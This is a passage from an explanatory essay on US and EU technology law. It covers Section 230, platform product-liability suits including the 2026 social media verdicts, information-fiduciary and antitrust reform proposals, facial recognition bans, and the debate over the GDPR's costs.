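Trade secrecy can also limit legislatures. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets could be property under the Constitution, and that the government owed compensation for revealing them where it had promised secrecy. A federal appeals court went further in 2002 and struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report their ingredients and allowed the state to publish them to protect public health.

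Kapczynski calls this encasement, meaning that the law protects a market arrangement from ordinary democratic change. She expects companies such as Google and Facebook to use the same argument against laws that would open up their data or algorithms. Legislators already accommodate such claims. SB 53, for example, lets AI developers remove trade secrets from the safety frameworks they publish.

### The platform that is not a publisher

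Suppose a rival posts a video falsely claiming that Ana's food put ten wedding guests in hospital. If a newspaper had printed the claim, she could have sued the newspaper. A bookshop that sold the newspaper would generally have been liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the claim was false. Online services did not fit easily into the legal category of either the newspaper or the bookshop.

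In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as a publisher. The investment firm Stratton Oakmont had sued over messages on one of Prodigy's bulletin boards and at first claimed $200 million. According to Chander's *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), the ruling alarmed the industry because the court relied on Prodigy's promise to control what appeared on its boards. A service could therefore reduce its risk by not moderating at all.

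Congress reversed the result the next year with Section 230, under which no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. This protection, a form of what lawyers call intermediary immunity, does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property claims, and Congress added an exception for sex trafficking in 2018.

The wording left open whether a service might still be liable as a distributor, like the bookshop. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled that it could not, and other courts followed. An anonymous user had advertised T-shirts mocking the victims of the Oklahoma City bombing and given Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received death threats and complained repeatedly to the company. The court feared that services would remove whatever anyone complained about if a complaint could make them liable.

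Ana can therefore sue her rival if she can find out who posted the video, but she can't sue the service, which can leave the video up after she complains and sell advertisements beside it. A film studio would be in a stronger position because, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a service that ignores a proper complaint about a pirated film can lose its protection from copyright damages. Chander attributes the difference to Hollywood's wealth and organisation, which people who suffer defamation or a loss of privacy do not have.

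### Data and rankings as speech

Ana might ask her state legislature for help, but the First Amendment can limit what the legislature does. The leading case on data began in Vermont, where pharmacies sold records of which drugs each doctor prescribed. Data companies turned the records into reports for drug makers, whose sales staff used them to choose which doctors to visit and what to say. A 2007 state law banned the sale and use of the records for marketing unless the doctor agreed.

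In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down Vermont's law by six votes to three. The majority treated the creation and sale of information as speech and objected that the law singled out marketing and drug companies while letting others use the same records. The dissenting justices considered the law an ordinary regulation of business. The majority suggested that a broader privacy law with few exceptions might be upheld, so the ruling does not prevent states from protecting data. But it gives companies a constitutional argument against laws that target a particular commercial use, which are often the easiest to pass.

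Companies have made similar arguments about rankings. In 2003 a federal court rejected a lawsuit by Search King, a firm that accused Google of maliciously demoting it in search results, because it considered the rankings to be Google's opinions. The Supreme Court considered social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), after Florida and Texas restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts for a fuller analysis, but the majority said that a platform engages in expression when it chooses and arranges other people's posts under its own content rules. The majority left open whether the same is true of a feed that responds only to what users do.

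Kapczynski thinks courts have extended free speech protection too far into commerce. She warns that if all computer code were speech, Volkswagen could have claimed a constitutional right not to write software that corrected its cars' emissions. In her view, the First Amendment should protect people's part in forming public opinion, which the code in a car's brakes does not affect. She acknowledges that search results are a harder case.

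A platform thus avoids a publisher's liability for the video about Ana but can claim an editor's rights when a state tries to change how it ranks that video. The two positions do not strictly conflict, because Congress wrote Section 230 partly to encourage services to moderate. But claiming an editor's rights can weaken the platform's immunity. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok had recommended. A federal appeals court reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own speech, as *Moody* suggests, Section 230 does not protect them.

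### From publisher to product

The strongest recent challenge to these protections relies on a different legal category, product liability. Under product liability law, a manufacturer can owe damages for an unsafe design or a missing warning, sometimes even if it was not careless. Courts traditionally applied this law to physical goods, not ideas. In 1991, for example, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the publisher of a mushroom guide, although two people who had relied on it needed liver transplants.

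*Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) concerned Snapchat's Speed Filter, which let users display how fast they were travelling. Many users believed the app would reward them for exceeding 100 miles per hour. In 2017, three young men in Wisconsin died when their car hit a tree at about 113 miles per hour, shortly after one of them had opened the app. Two of the families sued Snap over the filter's design. A district judge dismissed the case under Section 230, but a federal appeals court revived it because Snap could have made the filter safer without editing anything its users posted. The appeals court did not decide whether Snap was at fault. Snap removed the filter soon afterwards.

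*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the same issue for a chatbot. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed her to treat the app as a product in claims about defects in its design, but not in claims about the ideas it expressed. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and in January 2026 the company and Garcia agreed to settle.

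### The social media trials of 2026

The design argument reached juries in 2026. The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case was a young woman who had used social media compulsively since she was a small child and developed depression and anxiety. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, as defendants. The case was a bellwether, a test case that helps lawyers and judges predict the outcome of many similar ones.

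On 25 March, after more than 40 hours of deliberation (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026), the jury found that both companies had been negligent in the design or operation of their platforms and had failed to warn users adequately. The jurors split ten to two on the main questions of negligence, according to the Daily Journal, which was enough for a civil verdict in California. They awarded $3 million in compensation, 70 percent of it from Meta. They also found that both companies had acted with malice, which allowed them to add punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, as reported in Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Meta's total was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million.

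In 2023 the judge managing the California cases rejected the strict product liability claims, so the verdict did not establish that a social network is a product. She let the plaintiffs proceed on negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, and held that Section 230 did not bar claims about the platforms' own features. The plaintiffs' lawyers could therefore ask the jury to judge an app's design much as it would judge a car's.

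The day before, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million, more than 60 times the Los Angeles award, in a case the state brought under its consumer protection law. The two verdicts raised campaigners' hopes that courts would hold the industry to account for harm to children, according to ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026).

Neither company accepted the Los Angeles result. Google's spokesman disputed YouTube's category, calling it "a responsibly built streaming platform, not a social media site" (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). A Los Angeles judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta then appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026), and YouTube followed within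 days (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

The companies have a serious argument on appeal. Endless scrolling holds people's attention only if they want to see the next video, so harm caused by the design is hard to separate from harm caused by what users post. The two were easier to separate in *Lemmon*, where Snap itself had made the speed display.

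The sums were also small. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) called the $6 million minuscule for companies worth trillions of dollars. Many similar awards could still change a company's calculations, since each new plaintiff could base a claim on the same design.

### Liability and data in bankruptcy

Liability is worth less to injured people when the company cannot pay. A bankruptcy filing normally suspends lawsuits against an American company and leaves most people with injury claims to share whatever remains after secured lenders take their collateral.

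A bankrupt company can sell personal data as an asset. 23andMe, which tested customers' DNA, filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 while holding genetic data on millions of people. More than two dozen states sued to stop it from selling the data without each customer's explicit consent. In June a court approved a $305 million sale to a non-profit led by Anne Wojcicki, the company's co-founder and former chief executive. The non-profit promised to keep the existing privacy policies.

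Bankruptcy law restricts such sales. If a sale would break the company's privacy policy, a court must approve it after an independent ombudsman has had a chance to advise on users' privacy. But the customers' genetic data had still become an asset that 23andMe could sell to pay its creditors. The ability to turn an asset into cash is the last of Pistor's qualities of capital.

### Chander's defence of the industry's law

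Anupam Chander, then a law professor at the University of California, Davis, agrees with much of this history but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He argues that American officials deliberately shaped the law to help internet companies, and succeeded. He calls the result a "cobbled industrial policy", because nobody planned the whole of it. The Clinton administration preferred self-regulation, Congress passed Section 230 and other helpful statutes between 1996 and 2000, and courts read the protections broadly. Chander discloses that Google funded some of his research.

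His explanation centres on investors. In 2005 a start-up that let people share photos and videos might have had millions of users and no profit. An investor would hesitate to put in $100 million if one lawsuit over a user's post could destroy the company. Other countries offered less protection. Google and Yahoo, for example, put their search servers outside Japan because they feared its copyright law.

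Differences between American and European law remain, although both have changed since Chander wrote.

| Situation | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A service wants to use personal data for advertising | It can generally do so after giving notice, unless a particular federal or state law forbids it | It needs a legal basis under the GDPR, such as freely given consent |
| A person asks for the data a service holds about them | The right depends on the state and the kind of data | The GDPR gives a general right to a copy, with some protection for trade secrets |
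| A person complains about a defamatory video | Section 230 protects the service even if it leaves the video up | The service can lose its protection if it knows the video is illegal and does not act promptly |
| A studio complains about a pirated film | The service must remove the film promptly to keep its protection from damages | Large sharing services must also make best efforts to keep unlicensed works off their sites |

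Chander's most telling example, by contrast, is of a law that constrained technology firms. When Netflix let customers share their viewing on Facebook in 2011, it offered the feature in 44 of the 45 countries where it operated. It left out the United States, where a 1988 law on video rental records allowed damages of at least $2,500 for each disclosure without permission. This narrow privacy law kept two large companies from launching the feature there until they successfully lobbied Congress to change it.

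The international comparison is weaker evidence. The United States also had more venture capital, leading universities and a huge market with one main language. China produced large internet companies such as Tencent and Alibaba while holding them responsible for users' posts, although it also kept out many foreign competitors. Protective law probably helped Silicon Valley, but the comparison with other countries does not show how much it helped.

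Chander acknowledges the harms. Someone in Berlin created a fake dating profile of the actress Christianne Carafano with her real address, and Section 230 prevented her from suing the website. He compares such victims to the people who, according to the historian Morton Horwitz, bore the burden of American industrialisation when judges changed the law to favour industry. But he insists that the benefits were also widespread, because billions of people gained access to knowledge and a way to address the public.

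### The case for Section 230 as protection for speech

Chander's other defence concerns users more than companies. A service earns very little from any one post but could face a large claim for damages over it. If a complaint made the service liable, deleting the post would usually be safer than investigating. A restaurant owner could then get a truthful bad review removed by threatening to sue, and an employer could do the same with an accusation of harassment.

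People with little access to newspapers or television would lose most if services were liable for what their users post. Chander (2016), in *The First Amendment as Killer App*, gives the example of Black Lives Matter, whose supporters used a hashtag on Facebook and Twitter to find each other and organise protests without the traditional media. Section 230 did not cause that movement, but a service liable for every accusation against a police officer would have had good reason to remove many of them.

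This is a strong argument against making services liable for posts as soon as someone complains, but a weaker one against other changes, such as requiring a service to remove a post after a court has found it defamatory. It also does little to justify immunity for a feature like the Speed Filter, which Snap could have removed without silencing anyone.

### Who is to blame?

Critics could call the thesis trivial, since any business depends on laws that allow it to exist. Hale's reasoning applies as well to a hospital or a charity as to a data broker. The claim that law caused a harm is most convincing when officials had a realistic alternative and rejected it. The judges in *Zeran* could have treated online services like bookshops, and the judges in *Moore* could have recognised a patient's property in his cells, as some of their colleagues wanted. The claim is less convincing for Russia's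 use of social media in 2016, because a foreign government that wanted to inflame American disputes would have tried to under almost any rules.

Blame is harder to assign. Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 in response to online bulletin boards, eight years before Facebook existed. Some who argued for treating software as speech, including Cohen and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wanted to protect programmers from the government and Hollywood. Cohen helped lead a group of law professors that made the argument in court. Kapczynski, who belonged to the same movement for an open internet, accepts that its ideas helped large platforms grow, though its members did not want this.

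Companies had more choice, because a law that permits a practice does not require it. Facebook, for example, could have stopped apps from collecting data on users' friends well before 2014. Some firms also lobbied for the rules they later relied on, which makes it harder for them to claim that the law was imposed on them. Judges and regulators share the responsibility when they keep a rule after its effects are clear.

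A legislature can also know that a law contributed to a harm without knowing what to replace it with. Repealing Section 230 would give Ana a way to get the false video about her food taken down, but it would also give customers who never paid her a way to get her truthful post saying so taken down.

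## Proposals to remake the law

Most scholars who blame existing law want new rules, not only the repeal of old protections such as Section 230. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, would give platforms duties to their users like those a doctor owes a patient. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, has argued for limits on which businesses a dominant platform may own. Several American cities and the European Union have banned certain uses of technology. Viljoen wants democratic institutions to decide what companies may do with data, because she thinks individuals cannot decide it alone.

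### Duties like a doctor's

Doctors, lawyers and estate managers are fiduciaries, whom the law requires to put their clients' interests ahead of their own. Balkin (2018), in *The First Amendment in the Second Gilded Age*, argued that companies such as Facebook and Google should count as "information fiduciaries" for much the same reasons. The companies provide a specialised service and know a great deal about their users, who know almost nothing about how the companies work. Users have to trust them not to exploit this advantage.

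A company would owe its users a duty of care, which would include keeping their data secure. Under a duty of confidentiality, it could share the data only with others who accepted the same obligations. A duty of loyalty would forbid it to profit from the data at users' expense. The company could not escape these duties by rewriting its terms of service or privacy policy.

Balkin's main example is Cambridge Analytica. If Facebook had been a fiduciary, it would have had to vet Aleksandr Kogan before giving his app access to data about users' friends, check what he did with the data and act quickly to get it back. The FTC, by contrast, had to rely on Kogan's false promise.

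The duties would also affect governments. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin argues that officials should need a warrant for data that a person has entrusted to an information fiduciary. Data brokers would have to accept the same duties before they could receive such data. This would make it harder for them to sell records of people's movements to the agencies that worried Dario Amodei.

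In 2018 Balkin opposed a ban on targeted advertising, which pays for most free services. He wanted to forbid companies from manipulating or harming their users, but it is difficult to distinguish targeting from manipulation. The Data Care Act, which more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced in December 2018, would put his three duties into federal law. Senator Hassan, one of its sponsors, describes the duty of loyalty as a ban on using identifying data in ways that harm users. The original bill banned only uses that would cause foreseeable and material physical or financial harm, or that a reasonable person would find unexpected and highly offensive. A social network that steered a gambling addict towards a casino might break that rule, but one that tracked the same person to sell them shoes probably would not.

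Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, favour a stricter duty that covers how a company designs its service as well as how it uses data. Such a duty could apply to endless scrolling, for example, if it kept people online against their own interests. They point out that legislators must decide what loyalty should protect before deciding how much to demand.

### Users and shareholders

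Balkin invited David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, to write for his blog. In his post, *Balkanization on Balkinization*, Pozen (2019) said that he and Khan thought Balkin's proposal was probably beyond repair. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*, Khan and Pozen (2019) feared that the proposal would encourage complacency about the power of large platforms and distract from stronger regulation.

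Their legal objection is that Facebook is incorporated in Delaware, where directors must pursue shareholders' welfare within the limits of the law. Content that keeps people online may raise advertising revenue but harm users. Khan and Pozen expect directors to favour shareholders in such cases unless the law requires otherwise.

They also doubt the comparison with doctors. In *Symposium*, a summary of their essay, they note that a doctor needs intimate information to treat a patient, whereas Facebook does not need to track people across the web to let them talk to their friends. Patients also understand the basic terms of their relationship with a doctor, but surveys suggested that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users did not know that it collected data to classify their interests and traits.

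Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* answers the objection that duties to users would conflict with directors' duties to shareholders. The company would owe duties to users, while its directors would still owe theirs to shareholders. Goldman Sachs already works this way when it acts as an investment adviser. Delaware law does not let directors break other laws to raise profits, so directors who complied with a fiduciary statute would not breach their duty to shareholders. Tuch adds that if real loyalty to users required a different business model, Khan and Pozen should welcome the change.

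He is right about the legal conflict, but the commercial one remains. A company that earns nearly all its revenue from advertising has good reason to read "loyalty" as narrowly as a court will allow. The proposal therefore depends on how precisely legislators define disloyal conduct and who can enforce the definition.

Balkin responded in his 2020 essay with a more ambitious proposal than his earlier one. He agreed with Tuch that the duties were compatible, and said they would transform existing business models but could not replace antitrust law. The earlier plan, drawn up with Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard, would have shielded companies from state privacy laws if they accepted fiduciary duties. Pozen told the interviewer Andy Fitch that this was a bad deal for the public, because states had done much of the work of protecting privacy. In 2020 Balkin instead wanted platforms to earn their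 immunity from liability for users' posts by accepting the duties, letting other companies' apps connect to their services, and opening their algorithms to regulators.

Balkin also hoped that fiduciary status would help privacy laws survive challenges like the one that defeated Vermont's law in *Sorrell*, since a state can punish a doctor for revealing a patient's secrets. Pozen considers this unlikely. In 2018, the Supreme Court refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker constitutional protection, and a platform's relationship with its billions of users is much less personal than a doctor's with a patient.

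### Separating the platform from the shop

Since the late 1970s, American courts have judged most antitrust cases by whether a company's conduct harms consumers, chiefly through higher prices or lower output. This standard is known as the consumer welfare test. Khan (2017), in *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, argued that the test failed to capture how Amazon had gained its power. Amazon accepted low profits for years, priced some goods below cost and expanded into fields such as delivery and cloud computing. Many other businesses, including some of its competitors, came to depend on it.

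One of Khan's examples is Quidsi, an online nappy seller. Amazon cut its own nappy prices by up to 30 percent, and Quidsi's owners sold the company to Amazon in 2010. Under Supreme Court rulings, prices below cost are illegal only if the company charging them is likely to recover its losses later. Courts usually look for a later price rise on the same goods, but Khan thinks a platform can recover the money elsewhere, for example through the fees it charges other sellers.

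*The Flawed Analysis Underlying Calls for Antitrust Reform* (Atkinson and Ward, 2023) replies that she never showed Amazon's conduct to be anticompetitive. Atkinson and Ward wrote it for ITIF, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies. A marketplace has to attract both buyers and sellers, so a low price for one group may be meant to attract the other rather than to harm a rival. They argue that regulators can already tell the two apart by examining prices on both sides of the market.

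*The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (Khan, 2019) objects to dominant platforms competing with the businesses that rely on them, and proposes structural separation. The proposal does not depend on how the dispute over nappies is resolved. Suppose Ana, the caterer, sells bottled sauce through a large online marketplace. The marketplace can see how well the sauce sells, launch its own version and list it above hers. A legislature could forbid both the use of her sales data and the favourable ranking, but an official would have to find evidence of violations in the company's records and code. Under structural separation, the marketplace could not sell sauce at all, so it would have no rival product to favour.

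Legislators have imposed such separations before. In 1906 Congress barred American railways from carrying most goods they produced themselves, partly because a railway that owned a coal mine could deny wagons to other mines. Khan also describes separations in banking, television and telecommunications. Their purposes included fair competition, stable banks and a variety of media owners.

The main objection is that customers could lose a marketplace's cheap own-brand goods, which they may like just as they like a supermarket's. The boundary is also harder to draw for software than for coal. A maps app could count as part of a phone or as a product that competes with other companies' maps.

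Separation would also leave much of the public's complaint about data unresolved. A social network that owned nothing else would still make money by profiling its users, and several small networks might compete by profiling them more closely. Balkin warned in 2020 that relying on competition policy alone could make some threats to privacy worse. Pozen accepts that limiting market dominance would not solve everything, and suggests also banning some ways of earning revenue outright.

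### Bans and their exceptions

A ban spares officials from judging each use of a technology. In May 2019 San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using facial recognition. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, did the same that year, and Boston followed in 2020. Portland, Oregon, went further and barred private businesses from using it in places open to the public.

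Several of these restrictions did not last. From 2021, Virginia required local police to get the legislature's approval to use facial recognition, but a year later it let them use it under certain conditions. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 but allowed it again for violent crimes in 2022, after a rise in murders. California let a three-year ban on facial recognition in police body cameras expire at the start of 2023.

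Even a ban that remains in force may cover only part of the problem. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had asked neighbouring police forces to run facial recognition searches for them. San Francisco's ban did not bind the neighbouring forces. The New Orleans ordinance allowed police to search only for particular suspects, but it did not stop a private organisation from running a network of facial recognition cameras. The Post reported in 2025 that the city's officers had received live alerts from that network.

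The AI Act's bans are the largest current case, because they apply to companies and public bodies across the EU. Besides social scoring and the untargeted scraping of faces, the Act's original list includes harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race or religion. Companies that break these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than twice the maximum for breaking the rules on high-risk systems.

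The wording of the Act's bans leaves considerable room for similar uses of AI. An employer may not use AI to read workers' emotions from their faces, except for medical or safety reasons, but a shop may do this to its customers if it meets other legal requirements. The Act bans predictions of crime based solely on profiling or personality traits, so a tool like COMPAS, which also considers past arrests, would probably be classed as high-risk rather than banned.

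The Act generally bans police from using live facial recognition in public. A member state can permit it for purposes such as finding an abducted child or preventing a terrorist attack, normally with approval from a judge or independent authority. The Act classes searching recorded footage afterwards as high-risk and allows it under conditions. In 2025 Hungary authorised police to use facial recognition on people who attended banned Pride marches. Critics said this violated the Act, but the legal argument was partly about whether the system worked fast enough to count as live.

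Exceptions to a ban preserve the good uses that Microsoft's Brad Smith wanted to protect, but they bring back the case-by-case judgements that a ban is meant to avoid.

Some newer bans apply to a transaction rather than a technology. IAPP's *Notable AI, privacy bills hit finish line* reports that Connecticut has amended its privacy law to prohibit sales of geolocation data. Such a rule is simpler to apply because an official only has to show that someone sold the data, not what the buyer planned to do with it.

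### Data about one person, used on another

Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) objects to the assumption that data is mainly a matter between a company and the person it describes. Some reformers would let people own and sell their data, and others would give them stronger rights to refuse collection. Both leave each person to decide about their own data. But companies collect data largely to find patterns across a population, and they use those patterns to make decisions about other people.

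Suppose a lender offers its customers $5 each to share their phones' location, and 2,000 accept. The lender compares their movements with their repayments.

| Borrowers who shared their location | Number | Missed a payment | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often out between midnight and 5 a.m. | 400 | 60 | 15% |
| Other borrowers | 1,600 | 80 | 5% |
| All | 2,000 | 140 | 7% |

Most of the first group work nights. The lender concludes that night workers are a higher risk and charges them an extra $200 a year. Beth, a nurse, refuses to share her location when she applies for a loan, but her application says that she works nights, so she pays the extra $200 anyway.

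Beth's refusal did not protect her, because the lender learned the pattern from other people. No single one of those 400 people could have protected her by withdrawing, because the rate of missed payments among the rest would have been between 14.8 and 15.0 percent. Owning the data would not have helped either. The lender paid $10,000 for all of it, and if 1,000 of its borrowers are night workers, it collects an extra $200,000 from them each year.

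Viljoen calls the connection between a person and the company that collects their data a vertical relation, and the connection between people like Beth and the 400 a horizontal one. Individual consent can deal only with the vertical relation, but a legislature or public body could consider both. It might stop lenders from setting prices by working hours, even if every customer had agreed to share data. It might also let a transport authority use the same location records to plan night buses without asking each person, if it judged the benefit large enough and the safeguards adequate.

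Pozen starts from a similar idea, comparing data to pollution because collecting it can harm people who took no part in the transaction. He suggests taxes on collecting and keeping data, and liability for data "spills". Viljoen cares less about reducing the amount of data than about who decides what it is used for. Kapczynski likewise calls data "a social relation" and thinks the law should treat it as a question of democracy as well as individual dignity.

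The lending example also shows why such decisions would be contentious. If the lender could not treat night workers differently, it would have to charge everyone one price based on the average risk of 7 percent. Beth would pay less, but daytime workers would pay more than their own 5 percent risk justified. A public body would have to choose between the two groups, and night workers might be outvoted.

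Civil libertarians have a more serious worry, which is that a government able to order companies to hand over location records for bus planning could later use them to find immigrants or protesters. Viljoen's approach would need firm limits on how officials use data, and individuals would still need rights against the state. The Knight Institute's *Data and Democracy* describes repeated conflicts over the US census, including whom to count and who may use the results. It also reports an unintended effect of voter registration laws from the 1990s, which gave political parties more detailed data on voters. Where parties had more of this data, they put less effort into mobilising people on low incomes.

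### What governments have enacted

Of the four designs, only bans were widely in force by December 2026. Congress has not passed the Data Care Act. Senators introduced the latest version on 18 December 2025 and referred it to the Commerce Committee (FastDemocracy, *S 3570*, 2025). *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* describes national regulation as unlikely in the near term because of the federal push for deregulation.

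India's data protection law uses the language of fiduciaries. *Fiduciary relationships as a means to protect privacy* (Bailey and Goyal, 2020) traces this to a government committee's report of August 2018, which called organisations that process people's data "data fiduciaries" and those people "data principals". Parliament kept these terms in the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of August 2023. According to Latham & Watkins' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 vs. the GDPR* (2026), the government published the detailed rules in November 2025. Most of the companies' duties will not apply until 2027. The act requires companies to secure data and generally to obtain consent, but it imposes no general duty of loyalty. Its closest equivalent is its rules for children, which restrict tracking and targeted advertising.

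India has also enacted a limited form of structural separation. Since February 2019, it has barred foreign-owned online marketplaces from hosting sellers in which they hold a stake. Amazon reduced its stake in the parent company of Cloudtail, a large seller on its Indian site, from 49 to 24 percent so that Cloudtail could resume trading there. The rule does not apply to Indian-owned marketplaces, so it partly protects domestic business.

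The EU chose rules of conduct instead. Under its Digital Markets Act, the largest platforms may not rank their own products more favourably than competitors' or use sellers' private data to compete with them. The European Commission can order a company to sell part of its business only after repeated violations.

Collective control of data exists mainly in particular settings. German employees can elect a works council, and where one exists, the employer needs its agreement to introduce technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, an arbitration panel decides. The council can refuse on behalf of all employees, while no individual borrower in the lending example could refuse on behalf of the others.

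The EU's European Health Data Space, which became law in 2025, applies a similar idea to medical records. From March 2029, public bodies will decide whether researchers and companies may use the records for purposes such as developing treatments. Nobody may use them to set insurance premiums or target advertising. The law combines collective decisions about permitted uses with each patient's right to opt out.

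## The case that regulation costs more than it gains

Opponents of regulation argue that legislators neglect the loss of products that companies decide not to build because of a new law. Nobody can see this loss, whereas people can see the benefit of a ban on facial recognition if it works, because the police stop scanning crowds. Economists have tried to measure the loss by studying the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018.

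### Permission and the burden of proof

In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) argues that developers should be free to experiment with new technologies and release them without officials' approval, unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. Writing for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours market solutions, he rejects the precautionary principle, which he describes as the belief that developers must first prove an invention harmless.

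Thierer's argument starts from how little legislators know about new technologies. Many of the supposed harms are guesses, and people tend to overestimate unfamiliar dangers and underestimate their own ability to adapt. A regulator who blocks a dangerous product can point to the danger, but when a useful product never appears, people do not know what they missed. One of his examples is from 2013, when the US Food and Drug Administration ordered 23andMe to stop marketing health information with its $99 genetic test, partly for fear that wrong results would lead to needless treatment. It was easier for the public to imagine such a mistake than the illnesses that customers might have caught early.

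Thierer accepts precaution against harm that is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, and cites restrictions on possessing uranium as an example. This test excludes much of what angered the public about technology companies, because a loss of privacy is often intangible and low pay is reversible. The test is less clear-cut for advanced AI, because the accidents that California's SB 53 covers would be catastrophic, but experts disagree about how likely they are or how soon they could happen.

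### Relying on existing law

For other harms, Thierer would rely mainly on laws that apply to every industry. People can sue for trespass, invasion of privacy or breach of contract, and the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank with technology industry funding that also opposed Khan's antitrust proposals, takes a similar view. Its *A Policymaker's Guide to the "Techlash"* (Atkinson, Brake and colleagues, 2019) examines 22 complaints about technology and accepts that some have merit. It recommends "tech realism", or answering specific harms with specific remedies instead of bans, taxes or strict general rules. For example, it calls for more FTC action against websites that trick their users and a national privacy law that concentrates on substantial harms.

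The 2026 Los Angeles verdict against Meta and Google partly supports this approach, because it rested on ordinary negligence law. But it came only after the plaintiff had grown up using social media. In 2019, the ITIF guide described infinite scrolling, one of the features that plaintiffs in such lawsuits object to, as innocuous and probably good for consumers.

General law also has gaps. A lender that openly charges night workers more, as in the example of Beth, the nurse, deceives nobody, so a ban on deception would not stop it. Eric Loomis went to court but could not examine the formula behind his risk score. Thierer himself wants to keep platforms' immunity under Section 230 and have injured people pursue the user responsible, who may be anonymous or unable to pay.

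### Did the GDPR empty the app store?

The most dramatic estimate of the GDPR's costs comes from Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store quarterly from July 2016 to October 2019. The number available reached 2.8 million at the end of 2017, then fell by about 32 percent in a year. Around 600,000 apps disappeared in the quarter when the law took effect, compared with the usual 100,000. The number of new apps per quarter fell by 47 percent.

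The apps that disappeared together accounted for only about 3 percent of use. The new apps that were never launched mattered more. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, a costly law would deter only the least promising ones. But the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent, almost as much as the total number of new apps. The researchers concluded that developers could barely predict success, so the apps that were never launched must have included many that people would have liked.

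Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, offer another explanation for the disappearances. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and in 2018 it began its first large removal of outdated apps. The total number of apps in Apple's store had no comparable drop, though the GDPR also protected its European users.

This explanation fits much of the evidence that Janßen and colleagues used to blame the law. They found that 42 percent of apps from EU developers left the store within a year, compared with 38 to 50 percent of apps from developers in six countries outside the EU. They took the similar rates as a sign that the GDPR had affected developers everywhere, but a worldwide clean-up by Google would have produced the same pattern. It would also explain why the apps that disappeared had received few updates. Apps that asked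 for sensitive data were about twice as likely to disappear as others, but Google was removing apps that collected such data without a privacy policy.

Google's clean-up is a weaker explanation for the fall in new apps, because the number of new apps in Apple's store also fell by about half by late 2018. But the decline in both stores began in mid-2017, before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have been preparing for the law or running out of easy ideas. In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The GDPR therefore probably deterred some apps, but the study cannot show how many.

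### What the missing apps were worth

Janßen and colleagues also estimated the loss to consumers, using a model of how people choose between apps. They measured consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. Before the GDPR, this was about $90 a year for each Android user. They then removed 47 percent of apps from the model to simulate what would eventually happen if every new generation of apps were that much smaller.

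The result depends on how well developers can predict success and how easily one app can replace another. Each dollar amount in the table is the corresponding percentage of the same $90.

| Assumption | Fall in consumer surplus | Loss per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| Developers cannot predict success at all | 32% | about $29 |
| Developers can predict it slightly | 17.5% | about $16 |
| Developers cannot predict it, but apps replace each other easily | 13% | about $12 |

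To compare this loss with the gain in privacy, the researchers counted the sensitive permissions that apps requested, such as access to a user's location or contacts. The average fell from 1.42 to 1.32 per app. Earlier studies had valued avoiding one permission at $0.25 to $2.50 a year, so a person with 45 apps would gain $1.13 to $11.25 a year.

The loss is larger in every row, but in the last row it only just exceeds the highest estimate of the gain. The researchers also had little confidence in their dollar figures. Counting permissions leaves out other GDPR requirements, such as better security and the right to have data deleted. The researchers were "hesitant to draw policy conclusions" about the law from their results alone.

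### Venture investment

New companies often depend on venture capital, which investors may withhold if they expect a law to damage a business. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared deals in the EU with deals elsewhere before and after May 2018. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that investment in the two places would have continued to move in parallel without the GDPR.

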